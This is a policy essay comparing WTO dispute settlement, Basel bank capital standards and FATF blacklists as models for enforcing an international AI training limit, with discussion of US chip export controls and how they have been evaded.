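In 2022, WTO members set a 2024 deadline for repairing the dispute system. By February 2024 their negotiators had drafted most of a new procedure but left the section on appeals unresolved, and they missed the deadline. Trade ministers spent a day discussing wider reform at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, without a meaningful outcome. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), by two longtime observers of the organisation, found in September that nobody had reported any progress on dispute settlement since December 2024.

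Some diplomats became more hopeful when Brazil's ambassador took over as chair of the Dispute Settlement Body in April (Kanth, 2026, *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*). Progress since then has been very basic. In September the members agreed that they needed to relearn the history of the dispute system and of their earlier talks (Trade β Blog, 2026, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*). They have since held information sessions on topics such as arbitration and access for developing countries. Separate talks on wider reform are aiming for some kind of result at the next ministerial conference in 2028.

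One session covered making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void by abolishing appeals. This might suit American officials who doubt that the WTO needs a second court, but it would also restore binding rulings against the United States, which the US government may be trying to avoid. Trade β Blog also reports that members broadly want to keep making decisions by consensus, so the rule that allowed the block will probably survive any reform.

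### What this means for an AI treaty

Sceptics of a treaty can reasonably conclude that binding enforcement lasts only while the strongest members consent to it. The United States pushed for the WTO's strict procedure when it expected to win, then disabled the court after coming to see its rulings as a threat to US interests. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would be even easier to disable, because either the United States or China could leave the director-general's post empty by rejecting every candidate.

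A better-drafted treaty could keep officials in post until their successors arrive, let members choose them by majority vote, or provide that a first ruling takes effect if nobody is available to hear an appeal. Any of these rules would have made it harder for the United States to block enforcement, but none would have made it comply with rulings. A great power might also refuse to join a treaty that gave it no way to stop an unwelcome appointment.

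Through the MPIA, a group of willing governments, including rivals such as China and the EU, restored binding appeals among themselves within months, without amending the WTO's treaties or persuading the United States. Supporters of looser AI coordination could cite this as proof that mutual promises can work without the strongest state. But the MPIA's members already had detailed trade rules, working panels and a legal provision for arbitration, all of which came from a treaty.

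The comparison also fails because a limit on AI training depends more on which countries join. Two MPIA members can settle their own trade disputes whatever the United States does, and both benefit. A limit on AI training protects the countries that join much less if a leading AI power stays out, because a dangerous model trained there could still harm them. The MPIA is a better model for narrower AI disputes, such as whether one country must accept another's safety certificate. A group of governments could promise to arbitrate those disputes without waiting for the United States or China to join.

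## How non-binding bank capital standards have held

The MPIA repaired part of an existing treaty system. Bank regulators had no treaty when they first agreed on how much capital a bank must hold, and they still have none. Their standards have nevertheless lasted since 1988, through two major rewrites and a global financial crisis. Trager and others want a similar system for AI. Bank capital is a fair test of non-binding standards because the requirements cost banks money and every country has some reason to be lenient with its own banks.

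### From a committee decision to national law

Central banks and supervisors set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) to coordinate their work after two banks failed in 1974, Bank Herstatt in Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States. The banks that had dealt with them did not know what they could recover. Turmoil in world markets followed (Zaring, 2015, *Legal Obligation in International Law and International Finance*).

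The Basel Committee's decisions are not legally binding, partly because central banks and supervisory agencies generally cannot bind their countries. Verdier (2013) points out in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* that American agencies, for example, need the State Department's approval before making a binding international commitment.

Under the BCBS charter, the committee must consult the public on a draft standard, normally for 90 days. It then decides by consensus, and a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses the major decisions. Each member then takes the standard through its own country's rule-making procedure. In the United States, three agencies propose a rule, invite comments and vote on it. In the EU, the European Parliament and the national governments pass a law. A country may be stricter than the standard. A country that cannot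 copy the wording is supposed to come as close as possible to the same result.

Banks can therefore lobby twice, first when regulators negotiate the standard in Basel and again when their own country writes it into law, and a legislature can change what its regulator agreed to. On the other hand, the Basel Committee has no court that a country could disable by blocking the appointment of judges, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

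### How the 1988 accord came about

In the 1980s, large American and British banks lost heavily on loans to Latin American governments. The US Congress agreed to extra public spending on the crisis but demanded that banks hold more capital, according to the Cato Institute. American banks objected that this would put them further behind their Japanese competitors. Their objection was reasonable, since Zaring puts American banks' capital before the accord at about 6 percent, while another study puts the Japanese requirement at 4 percent. Zaring also cites research by the political scientist David Singer, who found that Japanese banks often ignored what rules they had. Congress responded by tying the increase to an international agreement.

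In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on a common capital standard. The two countries could require foreign banks to meet it before allowing them to expand in New York and London, the two main centres of international finance. Japan accepted a version of the standard later that year, after winning a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The final accord, which the Basel Committee published in July 1988, set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

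Scholars disagree about whether this bargain helped everyone. Verdier describes capital rules as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by loosening its rules whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all do so. A bank with little capital is more profitable in good years. If it fails, its shareholders lose only what they invested, and governments and other banks bear the remaining losses. A country might want its banks to hold more capital but hesitate to act alone, and an agreement lets countries act together.

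Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject this explanation. They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters without hurting American banks, and used the accord to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their view there were no joint gains, and Japan agreed only because the United States used its financial market power to take away the option of carrying on as before. A European Central Bank study quoted by Zaring found a similar view among some observers in Japan, who saw the accord as a conspiracy by Western banks to halt Japanese expansion.

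The concession to Japan and the later spread of the accord are hard to explain as a pure transfer of income. But Oatley and Nabors are surely right that Japan did not join just because it shared the others' fears. Singer, as Verdier summarises his research, combines the two explanations, arguing that strict international standards succeed when several major countries face similar crises at the same time and can compel others to join. In the early 1990s, regulators failed to agree on capital rules for securities firms because Britain was the only major country in a crisis and the United States and Japan were indifferent or hostile.

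### How a capital ratio works

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. The bank can lend it out like its other funds. If loans go bad, the losses reduce capital before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

The 1988 accord gave each kind of asset a weight to reflect its risk. Take a bank that holds 100 in government bonds, 100 in mortgages and 100 in loans to companies. The standard weights are 0, 50 and 100 percent:

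(100 × 0) + (100 × 0.5) + (100 × 1) = 150

At 8 percent, the bank needs 12 of capital:

150 × 0.08 = 12

The fixed weights were crude. A loan to the safest company in the country needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, so a bank had a reason to prefer the riskier loan, which paid more interest. The second accord, Basel II, appeared in 2004 and let large banks estimate risks with their own models if their regulators approved. Suppose the bank's model gives its mortgages a weight of 15 percent and its company loans 50 percent:

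| Holding | Amount | Weighted, standard | Weighted, bank's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 50 | 15 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 65 |

The bank now needs only 5.2 of capital (65 × 0.08), although it owns the same assets. A loss of about 1.7 percent of its total assets would use up that capital, compared with 4 percent before. The model might be right, but the bank profits from a low estimate, and its regulator may find it hard to prove that the estimate is too low.

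The final version of Basel III, from 2017, limits this with an "output floor". However low the bank's own figure is, its weighted assets cannot count as less than 72.5 percent of the standard figure:

150 × 0.725 = 108.75

The bank in the example would need 8.7 of capital, more than its model suggests but still less than the standard method requires.

### Wide adoption and hidden shortfalls

More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 standards, although the committee cannot give orders and most of those countries had no seat on it. Zaring considers international financial regulation the most successful kind of soft law. He writes that almost every bank of any size must now hold capital of roughly 8 to 10 percent.

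Countries often found it easier to adopt a rule than to apply it. By the mid-1990s, other regulators knew that Japan was letting its banks greatly overstate their capital, which was well below the Basel minimum. Verdier thinks these regulators probably tolerated this because Japanese banks needed time to recover from a crisis and no longer threatened banks in the regulators' own countries. Germany counted some preferred shares as capital, contrary to the accord, and no one could force it to stop.

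After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, several East Asian governments adopted financial standards in return for international loans. Verdier cites the political scientist Andrew Walter, who found that these governments often ignored the standards. Supposedly independent regulators took instructions from politicians, and banks used accounting tricks to appear to have enough capital. Foreign investors could not see much of this, and many did not care because they expected governments to rescue important banks.

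Regulators can also loosen a rule without changing it. They can tell bank examiners to be less strict, cut the examiners' budget or issue obscure technical interpretations. Other domestic regulators may not notice, and foreign regulators are even less likely to.

The financial crisis of 2007–09 exposed a problem with the Basel rules themselves, not simply with countries' compliance. To a large extent, the rules allowed banks to hold too little capital, and large banks had supported Basel II because they expected it to reduce their requirements. Verdier compares ordinary American commercial banks, which had to obey a limit on total borrowing as well as the capital rules, with the largest investment banks, which had no such limit under their looser regime, based on Basel II. The investment banks borrowed more and made more money until the crisis, when every one of them failed, merged or needed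 a government rescue.

The crisis hit most major economies at once, a situation in which Singer's theory predicts stricter standards. The committee agreed on Basel III in 2010, with the backing of G20 leaders.

### Peer review and the 2014 grades

In 2012 the committee began publishing reviews of whether members' rules matched its standards. Officials from other countries carry out each review. A Canadian supervisor led the team that reviewed the EU, and a Swiss supervisor led the team that reviewed the United States. Five of the seven other members of the team reviewing the United States came from EU institutions or EU countries, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014). The reviewers test how any departures from the standards affect a sample of banks, and the country under review can publish a reply.

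They grade each part of a country's rules and then the whole, on a scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The results for the two largest banking systems appeared on December 5, 2014, in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014) and the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014):

| Grade | United States | European Union |
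|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 7 parts | 8 parts |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 2 | 1 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | 1 |
| Overall | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

The EU did worse overall because its departures from the standards mattered more. It let banks hold less capital against loans to governments and small businesses, and exempted some derivatives contracts from a capital charge. Bruegel explains that European politicians wanted banks to keep lending to struggling governments and companies. The two worst American grades came from a law that stopped regulators from relying on credit ratings.

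American regulators found their review "somewhat negative in tone" but mostly fair, according to American Banker's *US makes progress on Basel III while Europe lags*. European lawmakers were angrier. *Europe barely passes global bank rules test* (Jones, 2014) quotes a joint statement in which members of several parties in the European Parliament dismissed the committee as "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency", and the committee could impose no further penalty.

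Criticism still changed many rules. Risk.net's *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that members had dealt with most of the 98 flaws that reviewers found, though some were slow. Bruegel offers one reason, quoting a senior policymaker's remark that "compliance is influence". A country that applies the current standard has more say over the next one. The EU had this advantage after it adopted Basel II quickly, but lost some of it in 2014. It still kept the exemption for derivatives, the most serious point, when it rewrote its bank capital law in 2024, so influence was apparently not enough to change its mind.

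Another major limitation is that the reviews only compare the text of a country's rules with the standard. They do not examine how strictly supervisors apply those rules or whether any bank has enough capital. Such a review would have caught Germany's preferred shares but might well have missed Japan's inflated figures.

### The final package in late 2026

According to the Basel Committee, its members agreed to apply the final Basel III standards, including the output floor, from January 1, 2023. Most missed that date. The committee reported that by the end of September 2025, the output floor and the revised rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80 percent of the 27 member jurisdictions, but the new rules on market risk, which cover banks' trading, in only about 40 percent. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third of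 members had put the whole package into effect, and that Turkey and India had not fully applied any of it.

In March 2026 the committee's oversight body announced that about 75 percent of members had implemented the standards or soon would, and that the others had plans to do so. MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026) summarised the statement. The three jurisdictions with the greatest weight in international banking have each postponed or softened some of the package:

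| Jurisdiction | Timing | Softening |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Most rules since January 2025; market risk due in January 2027 | Three years of relief from the market risk rules |
| United Kingdom | Postponed to January 2027 | Adjustments for loans to small businesses and infrastructure |
| United States | No final rule by December 1, 2026 | Large cuts to related requirements |

In 2023, US regulators proposed raising capital requirements by 16 percent for the companies affected. A 2024 version would have raised them by 9 percent for the largest banks. Both figures come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks lobbied hard against the 2023 plan (Portfolio, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026). In March 2026 the regulators replaced that plan with proposals that would cut requirements by 4.8 percent for the largest banks and 7.8 percent for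 smaller ones (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026).

The Basel part of the plan would slightly increase requirements for large banks, so the overall cut does not mean that the United States is abandoning Basel. *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks' Capital Requirements* (Getlen, 2026) reports the regulators' estimate that the Basel rules would add 1.4 percent and changes to an extra charge on the biggest banks would take away 3.8 percent, for a net cut of 2.4 percent. ABA Banking Journal took its higher figure of 4.8 percent from a memo by Federal Reserve staff. The United States would also stop the largest banks from using their own models to calculate these requirements (Holland & Knight, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, 2026). This is stricter than the output floor, which still lets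 a bank use its model to lower its capital requirement somewhat.

Part of the American retreat is therefore from rules that went beyond the international minimum, and Basel allows that. The retreat still leaves banks with less capital. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, recent final and proposed rules together would reduce one common measure of required capital by 5.6 to 7.9 percent. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the March proposals, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise" and said the United States could adopt Basel III without them (National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

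On December 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the Basel bank capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). A vote then would come nearly four years after the agreed date. In a pending lawsuit, the advocacy group Better Markets accuses Bowman of secretly meeting bank chiefs to shape the rules, and the Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the case as premature (Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

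American delay gave others a reason to wait. The Bank of England postponed its rules in January 2025, saying it wanted to know more about American plans. The European Commission postponed its market risk rules by two years. In June 2026 it adopted a "multiplier" to offset much of the rules' cost to banks. This will apply for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* reports that the Commission blamed delays in other major jurisdictions.

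Verdier expected such standards to weaken this way. As a crisis recedes, regulators worry more about their banks' competitiveness, and each country that relaxes its rules puts pressure on the rest. But the weakening has been limited. The EU applied most of the package, though two years late, and no major member has renounced the standards.

### Why finance relies on soft law

Trade and finance both matter greatly to governments, and the rules for both create winners and losers. Brummer therefore finds it puzzling that governments handle trade through a formal organisation with binding rules, but finance through informal bodies without them. He argues that the explanation lies in how financial rules are enforced. Even without a treaty on bank capital, a country that ignores the rules may lose standing with other regulators, worry foreign investors or face difficult questions from the International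 Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The FATF can also add it to a public list.

Supporters of this view add that informal bodies are fast, flexible and expert. Financial products change quickly, and regulators can revise a standard without asking legislatures to ratify a new treaty. Binding commitments are more valuable in trade, because an exporter that builds a factory to serve a foreign market wants the low tariff to stay in place.

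Verdier thinks history explains more. The governments that designed the post-war economic order expected to keep tight limits on capital movements, so they created no organisation to regulate private international finance. When that order broke down in the 1970s, regulators faced new cross-border problems and had no power to sign treaties. They improvised, and the arrangement suited those with the most influence over it. Regulators kept their discretion, large banks avoided stricter rules, and powerful governments could still act alone. On this account, the survival of soft law in finance is poor evidence that it works better than a treaty would. Verdier does not claim that a treaty would have solved every problem.

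The sceptics disagree with Brummer mainly about how strong the penalties are. The law professor Bill Bratton reviewed Brummer's later book in 2012 for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. He accepts that reputation restrains regulators but doubts that it does so reliably. He recalls that American companies in the 1980s broke unwritten promises to workers and creditors. Their managers had built a reputation for fairness over decades, and gave it up almost overnight when keeping it became too expensive. The European lawmakers' response in 2014 and the American delay both fit this pattern.

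Verdier's more basic objection to market pressure is that it makes little sense to rely on investors and depositors to enforce capital rules. Governments need the rules because these groups do not make banks hold enough capital on their own. Depositors have insurance, and many creditors expect a bailout. He notes that the rating agency Moody's saw no automatic link between a bank's regulatory capital and its credit rating. Investors may care if a bank breaks the rules, but mainly because they expect its national regulator to punish it.

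This seems right for an individual bank, but countries could still face pressure. A small country that wants its banks to operate abroad may adopt Basel rules because foreign regulators expect it. Large, rich countries, whose compliance matters most, face much less of this pressure.

Soft law has worked better where firms wanted a common rule. In 1998, for example, securities regulators agreed on a standard form for what companies disclose when they sell shares abroad. Using it saved companies time and money, so nobody had to force them. Verdier draws on research by Tim Büthe, who found that private standards tend to succeed when they solve a coordination problem and to struggle when firms have to accept a burden for everyone else's benefit.

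### How far the comparison with AI holds

A shared format for safety tests or incident reports is like the disclosure form. Developers would rather satisfy one set of rules than 20, and governments would get results they could compare. A limit on training is more like a capital requirement, since it requires a developer to give up something valuable to reduce a danger that falls mostly on others. Verdier's argument applies almost unchanged to such a limit. If customers and investors already rewarded developers enough for restraint, no limit would be necessary, so it would be unwise to count on them to enforce one.

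Foreign governments can also put pressure on banks more easily than on AI developers. An international bank borrows from foreign creditors every day and needs a host country's permission to open a branch. This gave the United States and Britain leverage over Japan in 1987, when Japanese banks wanted to expand in New York and London. AI developers want foreign customers too, but a company that already has its chips, staff and money can finish a training run without them. The United States also has less left to threaten Chinese developers with, because it already restricts their access to chips.

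Bank regulators shared a fear of bank failures spreading between countries because they had seen it happen in 1974, and they saw it again in 2008. A government that lets its banks run short of capital also endangers its own depositors and taxpayers, so it has reasons at home to be careful. A country that trains a dangerous model also bears some of the risk, but it may gain a military lead over its rivals, which weak banks cannot provide. If Singer is right that strict standards need several major powers to become alarmed at the same time, governments might not agree on a firm training limit until after a serious accident.

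Delay is also a bigger problem for AI rules than for bank capital standards. A bank with too little capital can raise more or cut its lending, so a critical review is useful even years later, provided the bank survives. The training run in the earlier example would take about 65 days, so it would be over long before such a review arrived. A delay like the American one on Basel III would also matter, because a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as training methods improve.

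The history of risk models is probably the most useful part of this record for designing AI rules. A compute threshold is crude in the same way as the 1988 risk weights, because it treats a harmless model and a dangerous one alike if they took the same amount of computation. Developers will reasonably ask regulators to use the developers' own risk assessments instead. Banks made the same request, then used their own models to lower their capital requirements. Regulators could adapt the output floor to AI by relaxing some rules for models with good assessments, while requiring a minimum set of tests and security measures for every model above the threshold.

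An AI body could copy Basel's peer review cheaply, and it fits Trager's plan to judge countries by their published laws. The body would need to go further than Basel and check how national regulators behave, for example by sampling their licensing decisions. Reviewers would still depend on what the government and its companies chose to show them, and developers might find ways around the compute threshold that no regulator had noticed.

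## Blacklists and market access as penalties without a treaty

The Basel Committee can do little to a country beyond publishing a critical review. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has no treaty either, but it can put a country on a public list, and foreign banks may then make payments slower and more expensive for everyone there. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and Trager counts about 200 jurisdictions that have promised to apply its standards. The FATF is the best precedent for his plan to penalise countries that regulate AI badly.

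### From evaluation to blacklist

The FATF's standards consist of 40 recommendations, which require governments to, among other things, criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and keep track of who really owns companies. Evaluators, often officials from other countries, then give each country one set of grades for how well its laws match the recommendations and another for 11 practical outcomes, such as whether supervision of banks works. Basel's published reviews have no comparable grades for outcomes.

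According to the FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country can face closer review if it falls short on at least 20 recommendations or gets the lowest grade for at least six outcomes. It can also face review if it refuses to allow publication of its evaluation or if a member nominates it as a particular risk. After a poor evaluation, the country usually has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF draws up an action plan with its government, asks for a high-level political commitment and adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. To get off the list, the country must complete nearly all of the plan and satisfy a visiting team that the reforms will last.

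The blacklist is for countries with more serious failings. The FATF calls on governments to require extra checks on business with these countries and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures such as limits on financial dealings. After the FATF's October 2026 meeting, the blacklist contained Iran and North Korea, which face countermeasures, and Myanmar, which faces extra checks, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF also removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco from the grey list at that meeting, leaving 18 of the 22 jurisdictions listed in June in its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

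### How banks make a listing expensive

Most of the cost of a FATF listing comes from banks, because the FATF itself cannot fine a country or block a payment. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse, who wrote a book about the lists, explained why banks act on them. National laws require banks to examine risky customers more closely, and regulators fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, was fined $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. But banks have no agreed way to measure the risk of doing business in a particular country. The FATF's list is simple and credible, so they build it into the systems that determine how carefully to check a payment.

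Customers in a listed country then wait longer for payments and pay more for them. Some foreign banks leave altogether because the business is too small to justify the extra checks. American law does not generally require them to leave. Grey-listing alone does not even oblige US banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a connection to the country, according to the National Law Review. But banks have a reason to be overcautious, because the fine for keeping a criminal could be far larger than the income lost by dropping a harmless customer.

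Blacklisting by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gives banks in listed countries an unusual reason to lobby for stricter regulation of themselves. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks dropped sharply after the FATF threatened to downgrade the country. Companies that handled money sent home by Filipinos abroad then pressed for new laws. Turkey, a FATF member, changed its laws only after the other members threatened to suspend it. Morse found that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most.

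### What listing changes

The strongest evidence concerns new laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. About 20 countries had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. None of the countries the FATF later listed had such a law in 2009, but almost all of them did within five years of listing, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted countries over the same length of time.

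The FATF did not choose these countries at random, and it also gave them a detailed plan and monitored them closely, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from financial pressure. Still, some of the worst performers overtook Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, and that would be hard to explain if the lists had no effect.

Researchers disagree more about how much a listing costs. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They used a machine learning method to choose which other influences to control for, such as American interest rates and credit ratings. Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, got a much smaller figure, 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For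 a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the two studies imply quarterly losses of very different sizes:

$25 billion × 0.076 = $1.9 billion

$25 billion × 0.013 to 0.026 = $325 million to $650 million

The studies partly measure different things. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of publishing the list, excluding anything banks had already done in anticipation. They also found that countries that complied and left the list regained only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows.

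The true effect on bank lending could be close to zero. When other researchers repeated Morse's analysis with 2,680 quarterly observations instead of 656, they could no longer detect any effect. They suggested that banks rely more on other lists and on companies that sell risk profiles of individual customers. Governments may therefore have changed their laws partly because they overestimated the penalty. A new AI body would at first lack the reputation of the FATF, which had existed for two decades before it began its current lists in 2010.

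Better laws have not always produced better results. The FATF (2022) reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But of the 120 countries that it and its regional partners had evaluated, 97 percent did poorly or only moderately well at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering, and only 10 percent had effective supervision. About half had adequate laws on revealing who owns companies, but only 9 percent applied them effectively. The FATF criticized many countries for taking a "tick box" approach.

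An AI blacklist would probably have the same weakness. It could get governments to pass licensing laws quickly, but a regulator might then approve every training run a favoured company proposed.

### Why weaker states appear more often

In early 2025 more than half of the grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). Afronomicslaw (2024) objected that Singapore, Hong Kong and Luxembourg, three of the largest suppliers of financial secrecy, had escaped listing. Morse pointed out that the United States also holds a great deal of hidden money because of its laws on trusts and real estate.

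Poor countries do have weaker systems. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, the FATF's president said in October 2026 that evaluators had given the lowest grade to 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries. But a weak system in a small economy may do less harm than a moderately good one in a financial centre that handles far more money. Listing can also hurt people who have nothing to do with crime. Just Security describes donors such as the World Bank treating whole countries as high-risk and delaying or stopping payments.

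The FATF (2024) has tried to correct this. It now gives priority to its own members, to rich countries and to countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and can give them two years to improve instead of one. It expects these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. An AI body should start with a similar rule, since a country with no large data centres poses little danger even if it has no AI law.

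### What an AI club could withhold

An AI club would need something to withhold that is as valuable as access to foreign banks. Trager's list of inputs runs from chipmaking equipment to finished models. Losing some of these would affect an offender much sooner than losing others. The timings below are rough judgements.

| Input | Main suppliers | When a cut-off would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
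| Lithography machines and their optics | Netherlands, Germany | After years, by limiting new chip production |
| Memory and chipmaking materials | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan | After months, once stocks ran out |
| Advanced AI chips | United States (design), Taiwan (manufacture) | After months, by limiting new data centres |
| Cloud computing | United States and countries that host data centres | At once, if the developer rents its chips |
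| The most capable models | United States | At once, but mainly for users |

Cloud computing is the most useful of these for enforcing a training limit, because a supplier can cut off a customer in the middle of a run. Governments have little experience withholding models from foreign countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights (the learned parameters) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

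The companies that sell chips and computing power would have to do the job banks do for the FATF. Governments would need regulators who can punish these companies, and few have them. A former OECD official writes in IPS Journal that only a few countries have an AI ministry, and that none of these ministries can investigate or penalise companies. The main exception is the US export control system.

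### What American chip controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It wanted to limit China's military and technological progress, not to punish China for breaking a safety rule, but the controls still show what withholding chips can do.

Chip controls did not stop China from building a chip industry. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were supposed to prevent. It concludes that the controls moved the technology elsewhere instead of stopping it.

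In December 2025 President Trump relaxed the controls and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. American officials hoped the sales would slow China's drive for chip independence while keeping the best chips out of its reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The formal rule, issued in January, required case-by-case approval, independent testing and checks on buyers, and capped shipments of each chip at half the number sold to American customers. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff.

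By the end of May 2026 it had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). The worked example in the first section needed 16,000 chips for about 65 days. If all the approved chips had arrived and performed about as well, they could have carried out some 55 such runs at the same time:

879,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 55

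Far fewer chips got through, partly because Beijing blocked them. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips. In November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipments without saying why.

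Chinese developers also found ways around the controls. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented in other countries could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* (The Indian Express) describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

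On November 16, 2026, the US government tried to close the rental route. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but nearly four years to complete the larger run in the worked example:

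10^24 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) = 3.3 × 10^6 seconds, or 39 days

The rule could therefore make it much harder to rent enough chips for a frontier run, but would do little to enforce a limit as low as the draft treaty's.

The controls have made frontier training harder and more expensive in China without preventing it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs goes too far in suggesting that the United States has lost its leverage. Chinese companies would hardly have asked for millions of American chips, or rented so many abroad, if domestic ones were good enough. Tencent's president said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But the Chinese government was willing to refuse chips that its companies wanted, so a threat to withhold them is unlikely to make it accept a training limit.

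Commercial pressure also worked differently than in banking. Banks in listed countries lobbied their own governments to comply with the standards, but Nvidia spent months lobbying the American government to relax the controls. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said other customers would make up for the lost revenue. An AI club would ask a few companies to give up very large sales, whereas a global bank can usually leave a small country without much loss.

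### The two states that are hardest to list

The United States and China are the countries best able to break a training limit and the hardest to list. The FATF has never had to discipline a country like either of them. Its blacklist contains three fairly isolated states, and two of them, Iran and North Korea, have stayed on it for years without complying. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the financial effect of grey-listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and foreign capital.

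An AI club could hardly use American chips and cloud services to penalize the United States. Blacklisting China would also add little to the controls it already faces, unless Washington was willing to lift some of them in return for compliance. Tightening the controls further could provoke Beijing, which threatened countermeasures after the November rule. The United States showed that its policy can change when it relaxed controls in December 2025, but it asked for tariff revenue and checks on buyers, not limits on Chinese AI training.

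Listing would work better against other countries that host large data centres. The November rule already comes close to a list drawn up by one government. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions. Malaysia announced the same month that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, though it may have had other reasons. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, a shared list could help stop their companies from moving forbidden training runs to a third country.

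### Would such penalties be legal?

WTO rules prohibit most bans on imports and exports. They also generally require a government to treat goods traded with any member no worse than goods traded with any other country. Refusing to sell chips to listed countries would probably break both rules, so the club would need an exception. Similar exceptions apply to services such as cloud computing.

The security exception is the most obvious choice. It lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including trade in nuclear materials or military supplies and a time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government can decide for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed.

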